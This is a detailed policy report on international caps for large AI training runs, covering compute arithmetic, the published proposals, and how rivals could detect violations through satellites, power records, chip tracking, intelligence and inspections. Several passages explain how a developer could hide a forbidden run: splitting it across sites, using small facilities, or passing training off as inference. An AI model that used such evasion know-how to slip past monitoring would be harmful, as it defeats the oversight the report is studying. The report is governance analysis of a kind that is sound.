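# Would international limits on large AI training runs change what developers do if verification is weak?

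## What would an international limit on AI training runs ask of developers?

Companies train modern AI models by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a program and adjusting billions of its internal numbers until its output improves. The largest training runs occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have proposed that states agree to limit how much computation any one run may use, mainly because they fear that someone will build a system that people can no longer control. No such agreement exists. Most of the proposals rely on inspectors and monitored data centres, which neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, has offered the other. States would probably find it easier to sign a limit without these checks. In this report, a developer is any company, laboratory or state project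 that trains models near the largest scale of its day. Whether such a limit would change what developers do depends first on what it would require of them.

### The size of a training run

A training run is the entire computation that produces or substantially improves an AI model. Engineers measure its size as a total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

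Four quantities determine that total:

run size = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Much of this literature uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit of computing power. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes that the developer gets 40% of that speed. A hundred-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so on 100,000 H100s it would use 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

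Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (adjustable number in the model) for each fragment of text it processes. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments would therefore take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations (FLOP).

A developer knows nearly all of these inputs before the run starts, so it would seldom break a limit by accident. Outsiders have to guess them. If they assume the chips ran at 50% of full speed for 160 days, when the truth was 40% for 100 days, their estimate of the run's total computation will be double the real figure.

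Proponents of a limit worry about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that directly, so they use training computation as a proxy. With methods held equal, models that took more computation to train have tended to be more capable. Computation also needs hardware that has to be made, shipped and powered, whereas a better training algorithm can be sent by email. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that checking is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Few firms can supply them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography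 machines.

A fixed limit on training computation would allow more capable models over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach a given capability with less computation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that states would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same capabilities. Nobody knows where the limit should start, either. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can say what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and they set their own limit low for that reason.

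### Where the proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight published proposals for international AI agreements. Half focus on methods of checking and leave the size limit open, while the other half include specific limits. The lowest limit is from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants superintelligence research halted. The others are in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The last column of the table applies the formula above to 10,000 H100s at 40% of full speed.

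| Proposal | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Forbidden hardware speed (FLOP per second) | Time to reach the forbidden size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none given | about 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given | about 1 month |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | about 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | about 8 years |

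The highest proposed cap is a thousand times the lowest, so the proposals would affect developers very differently. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's models and hardware, published the largest public estimate for a real run, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. That is 500 times the cap of Scher and colleagues, 50 times that of Al Ramiah and colleagues, and half of what Miotti or Aguirre would allow. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would therefore not have prohibited any run that Epoch had recorded by then. Whether it would constrain any developer at the end of 2026 is unknown, because the developers of this year's closed models don't disclose the size of their runs and no public estimates exist.

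The cap of 10^24 FLOP would immediately restrict more than just the largest developers. Scher and colleagues list models that exceed it, including DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download these two models. Under their draft, people could keep using such models, but no developer could train a new one at that scale. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring from the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs would need neither.

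Lower caps are harder to verify because smaller facilities can exceed them. A developer with 1,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that facilities of that size are much harder to find than those with 10,000 H100s.

Under Miotti's proposal, unless a developer joined several clusters together, it would run into the limit on hardware speed long before the cap on total training compute. A cluster at the proposed ceiling of 10^19 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, would need eight years to reach the forbidden total. Aguirre's ceiling is ten times higher, which reduces the time to nine or ten months. Speed limits also affect what arms controllers call breakout time, the time a violator needs to turn a breach into an advantage that others can no longer answer. If no legal cluster is fast, the violator's breakout time includes the time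 needed to assemble the hardware.

Every cap also needs a rule for counting computation. Developers often improve a finished model with further training, called post-training, which may use far less computation than the original run. If each round counted as a new run, a developer could exceed the cap in small steps. Scher and colleagues would therefore separately prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for a modification that increases what the model can do, which someone would have to judge rather than calculate.

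The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would limit research as well as computation. It would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to check, because a better algorithm can make a cap on computation ineffective. For a developer, this is far more intrusive than a limit on run size, because it restricts what its staff may work on.

### Caps, reporting thresholds and pauses

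Compute limits impose two kinds of duty on developers. A compute cap sets the maximum total FLOP that a training run may use. A reporting threshold is a run size above which the developer must declare the run or obtain a licence before going ahead. Existing laws already contain reporting thresholds. The distinction is less clear where an authority can refuse licences, because refusing every application would amount to a cap. In the proposals of Miotti and Aguirre, licensing starts at the lower figure, while in that of Scher and colleagues, monitoring with prior approval starts there.

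When checks are poor, a reporting duty is easier to break than a cap. A developer can break a reporting duty by staying silent, but to break a cap it has to buy or rent the chips, power them for months, and eventually use the result. A binding cap also demands more of an honest developer, which must give up the model it wanted to build, while reporting requires some paperwork and perhaps the disclosure of some secrets.

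A pause stops all training, or only training beyond the current frontier, for a set period or until some condition is met. A cap has no end date and allows any run below it, so a cap at 10^27 FLOP would let a developer whose largest run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP double it. In practice, a low enough cap works as a pause for the biggest developers, and Scher and colleagues call their agreement a halt that could last for decades.

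### Verification and enforcement

Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. Enforcement is what the parties do to secure compliance, including how they respond to a breach, whether through sanctions, withdrawal or sabotage, or domestically through fines or prison sentences. States can have one without the other. A satellite may reveal a forbidden data centre that nobody is prepared to act against, and a government may punish a rival on suspicion alone. Some of the literature does not distinguish the two. Koopmanschap and Barten keep to the technical side and acknowledge that their analysis ends at detection, so it does not cover the response or whether that response would deter violations. They also do not address how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

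Under an international limit, each state would check its own companies, and states would also check each other. An American regulator could, in principle, audit an American developer thoroughly while the Chinese government had only the US government's word that the developer had complied. From here on, "weak verification" refers to weak checking between states.

Strong verification means agreed access that is likely to reveal a serious breach in time to respond. Examples include inspections, chip registers and tamper-evident records of chip use. Weak verification means relying on declarations, public information, leaks and each side's own intelligence, with a substantial chance that a breach goes unseen. That intelligence includes national technical means, the arms control term for remote monitoring that a state does without the other side's help, such as by satellite or by intercepting signals.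 A real agreement could fall anywhere between strong and weak verification.

Very little of the verification in the published proposals is weak. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of where chips are. Six provide for challenge inspections, which one party can demand when it suspects a violation. Five would have compute users report their usage, and four would build remote shutdown switches into the hardware. The draft by Scher and colleagues would move AI chips into monitored facilities. They explain that the parties do not trust each other, so each must be able to satisfy itself that the others have no secret project.

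Much of what these plans ask of developers is therefore cooperation with verification. Under strong verification, a developer would admit inspectors, account for its chips, submit its plans before training and perhaps rerun part of a workload so that others could confirm what it was. Without foreign access, the international demand would only be to keep the run below the limit and report it truthfully. Any other requirements would be up to the developer's own government.

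### What would count as a change in conduct

A developer can comply with a limit that has no effect on it, meaning that it does what it would have done anyway. Suppose states cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP. A company that had planned a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP can go ahead with it unchanged. A limit can also affect a developer that breaks it. A company that had planned to use 5 × 10^27 FLOP might cheat cautiously, using only 2 × 10^27 FLOP, spreading the run over several sites and finishing a year late.

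An international limit could change the size of developers' training runs, when they carry them out, what they disclose about them, and where they put their effort. Developers may postpone a run, or hurry to finish it before the limit takes effect, which would be a change in the wrong direction. A company may start publishing its run sizes because a treaty calls for it, or stop because the figures have become incriminating. Developers may also move engineers and chips from large training runs to better algorithms, strings of smaller runs, or letting finished models compute for longer on each question. Shifting effort from what an agreement limits to what it leaves unrestricted is called substitution, and it is a change in conduct even where it defeats the purpose of the cap.

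All of this requires guessing what would have happened without the agreement. The main risk is a selection effect, where a treaty looks successful because the states that joined, or the companies under them, would have behaved the same way without it. A government whose developers lack the chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP gives up little by promising not to allow one. Better evidence would come from plans and chip orders that predate the promise, or from comparable developers outside it. Weak verification also makes this harder, because rivals that cannot observe a training run cannot tell whether it was scaled down.

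### Diplomacy in December 2026

No state has agreed to an international compute cap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

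According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US-China dialogue to involve sharing good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He did not commit the United States to a slowdown. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent. This restricts how large a training run a Chinese developer can attempt, but the United States imposed it on a rival without accepting a matching limit itself.

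Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence for this understanding is thin. No written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi called for AI in general to remain under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech portal volny.centrum.cz, adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems,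 and that neither rules nor a way to check compliance had appeared. It also notes that Joe Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump has since said that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). But VOA reports that he also opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent insisted that the United States must stay ahead in the AI race and treated the military understanding as a separate matter.

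In the newest step, a domestic one, American officials met AI companies in early December about the voluntary accord that Trump and company leaders had signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists the accord's commitments, none of which limits the size of a training run: internal controls that track what models can do, internal teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee those teams. The companies have promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and the White House wants the committee to meet by January 31, 2027.

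## How much could rivals see without inspections?

Without inspectors, a government would have to judge from outside whether a rival's developers were keeping to a cap. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) reports that, under some treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union tracked each other's nuclear weapons using only satellites, and presumably spies. A forbidden training run would be harder to detect this way because a data centre, unlike a missile silo, has many uses. An outsider would have to find the chips and then work out what they were being used for, and most outside evidence helps only with finding them.

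### Buildings, heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a large cooling plant, which shows up in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten measure facilities in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents has to shed about 10 MW of heat, which takes rows of tall cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, but the building needs only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cluster of them beside such a small building looks odd. A facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket. A facility of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

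Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find on a program Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Four is a small sample, and they acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

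*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests adding infrared images, which could reveal the heat from a concealed site. The paper points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to evaluate what states report about their nuclear activities. But the agency also uses the images to plan inspections, and under weak verification nobody could visit a site that looked suspicious.

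Electricity records might help a rival identify data centres, because they draw steady power day and night while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, some drawing up to 500 MW. A rival would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a facility that generates its own power leaves no such records.

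Large sites give early warning because outsiders can watch them being built. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows how much outsiders can learn in a country with open records. Using satellite images, regulatory filings and information about Google's chips, Epoch estimates that this Nebraska data centre had about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for computing in September 2026. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. But Epoch can only speculate that the user is Google DeepMind. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it.

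That gap is serious for a cap on total computation. The Omaha site could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in about 145 days if its chips achieved 40% of full speed. It could also spend the whole year answering customers' questions without training anything. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power use and similar measurements would reliably distinguish training from answering questions if a state were trying to mislead. A developer could therefore break the cap inside a known data centre.

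More efficient chips will make heat a poorer guide to computation. Epoch's figures for Omaha imply about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent now and 0.44 kW in 2028. At those rates, a 10 MW facility would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and about 23,000 in 2028. Satellites might still find the building, but it could do almost three times as much training with the same heat output.

### A small run and a large one

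Suppose one developer breaks a cap of 10^24 FLOP using 1,000 H100s, while another uses 100,000 of them for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's. At 40% of full speed, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the runs would take:

10^24 ÷ (10^3 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or 145 days

Assuming 1.4 kW per chip, including servers, networking and cooling, the first developer would need about 1.4 MW and the second about 140 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use 1 kW per chip, which would lower both figures but keep the ratio between them the same.

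| | 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Duration | 29 days | 145 days |
| Power | about 1.4 MW | about 140 MW |
| Outside appearance | similar to a hospital or large shop | large industrial site |

The smaller run would be very hard to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw at least 1 MW, not counting the hospitals, hotels and cold stores that look much the same. An agency that received a tip-off on the run's first day would have four weeks to confirm it before the run ended.

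The larger run would need fourteen times the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. It would last nearly five months, and outsiders could also watch the construction beforehand. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state would struggle to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they do not rule it out.

The lower the cap, the harder a breach is to see from outside. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would constrain many developers, but almost any of them could break it unseen, and the Omaha site could do so in about three and a half hours. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would be easier to monitor because few sites could break it quickly, but it would constrain few developers. Breaches would become harder to detect if states have to keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve.

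Developers can also split a large run across several data centres, and they are getting better at this distributed training. Scher and Thiergart warn that a ban on large runs would push violators towards it, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. Outside observers would face the same problem with fewer tools for monitoring those sites.

### Chips and their owners

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Sales records and customs data can reveal a build-up of chips before any training starts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that financial intelligence might detect payments for rented chips or a burst of hiring.

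Public researchers have already traced many chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified the owning company for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is loose because a million chips is ten times the number in the larger example above.

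Outsiders may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch had located the facilities holding only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large facilities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is more optimistic. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, he argued that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. Both figures may be right, because Kokotajlo is counting what owners could report and Epoch counted what outsiders had found. Even if only 1% of the 20.2 million chips were outside those data centres, that would be about 200,000 chips.

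Outsiders also miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* counts allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Access to sales records would also differ, since Washington can demand them from Nvidia but not from a Chinese manufacturer, and the reverse is true for Beijing.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimated that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group thought there was an 80% chance that the true figure was within this range.

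That range would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, treating each as an H100. At the low end, a hidden project could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in a day and a half but would need two years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the high end, the larger run would take about seven weeks.

This estimate is a guess by a team whose members disagreed and describe themselves as very uncertain. It assumes that the United States competently carries out the plan's verification measures. With weaker checks, China could presumably hide more. The estimate gives a quantity of chips, but not how likely the United States would be to find them or how long that would take. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate this either, because they think it depends on intelligence capabilities that the public cannot assess.

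### Published research and released models

Developers reveal a lot about their work when they publish papers or release models. If a company lets people download a model, outsiders can count its parameters, which helps them estimate the size of the training run. If the company only sells access, they can still test what the model can do. A surprisingly capable model would raise suspicion, but its developer could attribute the improvement to better algorithms or data, and that might be true.

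A developer hiding a training run would probably not publish anything about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that monitoring public research could detect rule-breakers who are not trying to hide. Such monitoring might still matter for companies that want customers, since a model they can never sell is worth much less to them. It would matter less for a military project, or for a company that used the model only for its own research.

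Publication also comes late. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that if a regime detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model, other states get no warning. They could punish the violator, but they could not prevent it from having the model.

### Spies and insiders

Intelligence agencies could plausibly find out what the chips are doing. A year-long investigation by Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, concluded that attackers could steal or surveil closely guarded models at the top AI data centres, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the companies are similarly exposed because their employees often change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal messaging systems.

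If they are right, China may already know a good deal about American training runs. But this evidence is mostly about American companies, and a limit would also depend on what the United States can learn about Chinese ones. Without inspections, the country that is worse at keeping secrets would be easier to check, and its government might resent that.

Technical eavesdropping has limits too. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that most of a training run's traffic passes between chips inside the building, and that a developer can disconnect the whole network from the outside. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion.

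*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that agencies start by identifying the researchers and organisations most likely to take part in a secret project. It suggests interviews, recruitment stings and research into lie detection. Several of these would be much easier to use at home than in a rival's territory.

Insiders could reveal a breach before the run begins. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six kinds of evidence that could support an agreement. They consider whistleblower programmes among the most ready because they need no new technology, and treat satellite images and public information only as supplements. But they are unsure how well whistleblowing would work, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Exposing a state project to a foreign government would be far riskier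 for an employee than reporting a company to their own government.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* says that leaks become more likely as more people learn about a project and as its importance grows. That should help rivals learn about the largest runs. But AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that companies will separate their teams more strictly and need fewer people as AI takes over research. If so, leaks would become a less reliable source of information as the runs became more important.

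Good intelligence might convince a government that its rival had cheated, but the government might still be unable to persuade its allies without revealing its source. Baker and colleagues note that other countries find it hard to check what a national agency claims to know.

### What strong verification would add

Inspectors with access to the data centres could start to find out what the chips were being used for. A chip register would record where each chip was, and inspectors could count the chips to confirm it. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator would also log every job, and inspectors would check the log, perhaps by rerunning some of the jobs. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip time was too little for a forbidden run.

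The accuracy this requires also depends on the cap. To rule out a run of 10^27 FLOP at the Omaha site during one year, inspectors would have to account for about 60% of the site's computing time, or all but 145 days. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for all but three and a half hours.

Researchers have been fairly optimistic about building such a system, usually with conditions. Harack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One version would need new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides trusted. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo argued that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

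Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about the technology. They think inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of development. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues likewise expect that, without substantial further research, states could get around monitoring devices in or beside the chips.

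In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Safe AI Forum, November 24, 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They judge that some are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing. The more technical schemes therefore still seem some way from use, two years after Scher and Thiergart's paper.

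AI Frontiers argues that states need not wait for them. It proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, which would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, enter data centres, see how the company was using its chips, and read but not alter its internal messages, work logs and code. AI Frontiers says that most AI companies already record much of this information, so giving inspectors access could be fairly simple. Inspectors could also use AI systems to search the records for possible violations.

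This would let rivals check things that a limit on run size misses, such as post-training or the use of AI to design new AI without human direction. They would also have a good chance of noticing a large run while it was in progress. I see no obvious technical reason to doubt that part of the argument.

 

Sites that the inspectors do not know about are the harder problem. AI Frontiers proposes looking for them by auditing chipmakers' production and sales, then comparing the total with the chips that companies have declared. Whole-Lab Inspection would therefore still depend on the chip accounting described above, which has gaps.

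AI Frontiers argues that countries could let their rivals read their AI companies' code because states can already steal most of these secrets, so inspections would give away little more. This may underestimate what inspections would reveal, since a spy gets only some of the secrets and risks being caught, while an inspector would have a legal right to see nearly all of them. AI Frontiers compares its plan to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's warheads. Unlike counting warheads, though, reading an AI company's code might teach a rival how to build a better version.

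### Why states may refuse access

Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists who have studied this problem in older arms agreements. They argue that arms control is rare because a state that sees enough to know its rival is complying may also learn things that help it in a later crisis or war. The danger is greatest when outside monitoring is not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen together.

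Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are worse than others in this respect. They ask how easily an observer can tell the forbidden use from the permitted one, and how closely the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and is kept separate from civilian life. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets.

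Daley places AI computing between the two. A large cluster is a visible industrial installation, but customers, researchers, spies and soldiers may all use the same chips. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites it uses for military work.

Even if states agree on access, they have to decide how much verification is "adequate". Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley describes it, treats this as a political judgement. Scientists can estimate how likely a method is to miss a violation, but governments decide how much of that risk to accept.

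In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

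Opponents of a full ban also argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Someone will always be able to describe a training run that monitors might miss, and Daley expects similar arguments about compute caps, some pointing to real defects and others meant to block an agreement.

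His main argument is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of espionage. Better AI may speed up the cycle, because a system that is good at finding violations in monitoring data is also good at finding secrets in it.

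A weakly verified agreement would avoid the fight over access, but the doubt would remain, and opponents could use it from the start. To slow the cycle, Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that let the inspected state check what they collected. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

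Daley also wants the two countries to test methods together before they harden their negotiating positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear testing, spending two decades developing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI is moving too fast for a process that long, and suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

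## How would a promise between states bind a company?

An international compute cap would be a promise between governments, not developers. If rivals can see as little from outside as the last section suggests, a company planning a forbidden run would worry mainly about its own government. That government would first have to turn the promise into law and give someone the power to enforce it. Those who supply the developer with chips, money and labour could also press it to comply.

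### From a treaty to a criminal law

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has never had inspectors. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, by taking "any necessary measures", which each government chooses for itself.

The United States joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but had no criminal law specifically to carry it out until May 1990, when President George H. W. Bush signed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. The act punishes anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, or helps a foreign state to do so, with up to life in prison. An American laboratory that broke the treaty would therefore risk FBI investigation and prosecution even if foreign governments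 could not detect its work. Article IV also required the Soviet Union to prohibit and prevent such work on its territory, but the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme anyway.

A delay of that length would make a compute cap useless because training compute grows so quickly. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) writes that training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, which OpenAI had released only four years earlier.

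American law would probably delay a treaty's effect on companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty capping compute would almost certainly need such a law, because it would require licences and penalties. A president can act faster by executive order, but the next president can revoke it. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about runs above 10^26 operations, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

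At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and one of its sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

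The White House has opposed even reporting duties. It wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah bill with the same threshold, and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An administration that signed a compute cap would have to impose much stronger rules than those in the Utah bill.

### What existing AI laws can reach

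The European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act already have rules that depend on the size of a training run.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run size | above 10^25 FLOP | above 10^26 operations | above 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents | publish a safety plan, report on new models and serious incidents | publish a safety plan, report serious incidents |
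| Start | duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who can check or sue | the Commission's AI Office | state attorney general | attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

California and New York impose their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires outside audits of developers' safety work.

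None of these laws caps the size of a run. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, though the developer may argue that its model doesn't. Al Ramiah and colleagues would set a ban at that same threshold.

The laws also start to apply at different points. Under the EU law, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before the run ends. But that law mainly covers models put on the European market, so a company that kept a model for its own research could fall outside it. California's law covers a developer once it has begun a large enough run, and the largest developers must also tell the state about risks from models they use internally. California's approach is better for a compute cap, because the run itself would be the offence.

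The size of the fines matters too. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from the last section, which occupied 100,000 H100s for 145 days, would cost about $700 million. California's maximum fine for one violation would add about 0.14%, which a company could treat as a cost of doing business. It could hardly treat the EU's fine that way, since a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The EU can also order a model off the market.

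To turn these laws into a cap, a government would need the power to block a run before it starts. Belfield describes how a reporting duty could grow into that power. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, as companies already do for rocket launches. Auditors would receive usage reports from the largest data centres and might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. Regulators would halt runs that broke the rules.

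A government could do all of this at home without foreign inspectors, because it can demand records, search buildings and question employees under oath.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has suggested that the Commerce Department should be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's head of federal affairs making this proposal. But a court could only judge a model that a developer had already trained, whereas a cap is meant to stop the training run.

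### Chips, money and staff

A developer that evades the regulator still needs hardware. Belfield proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Chipmakers and cloud providers would then have to refuse some customers or risk punishment themselves.

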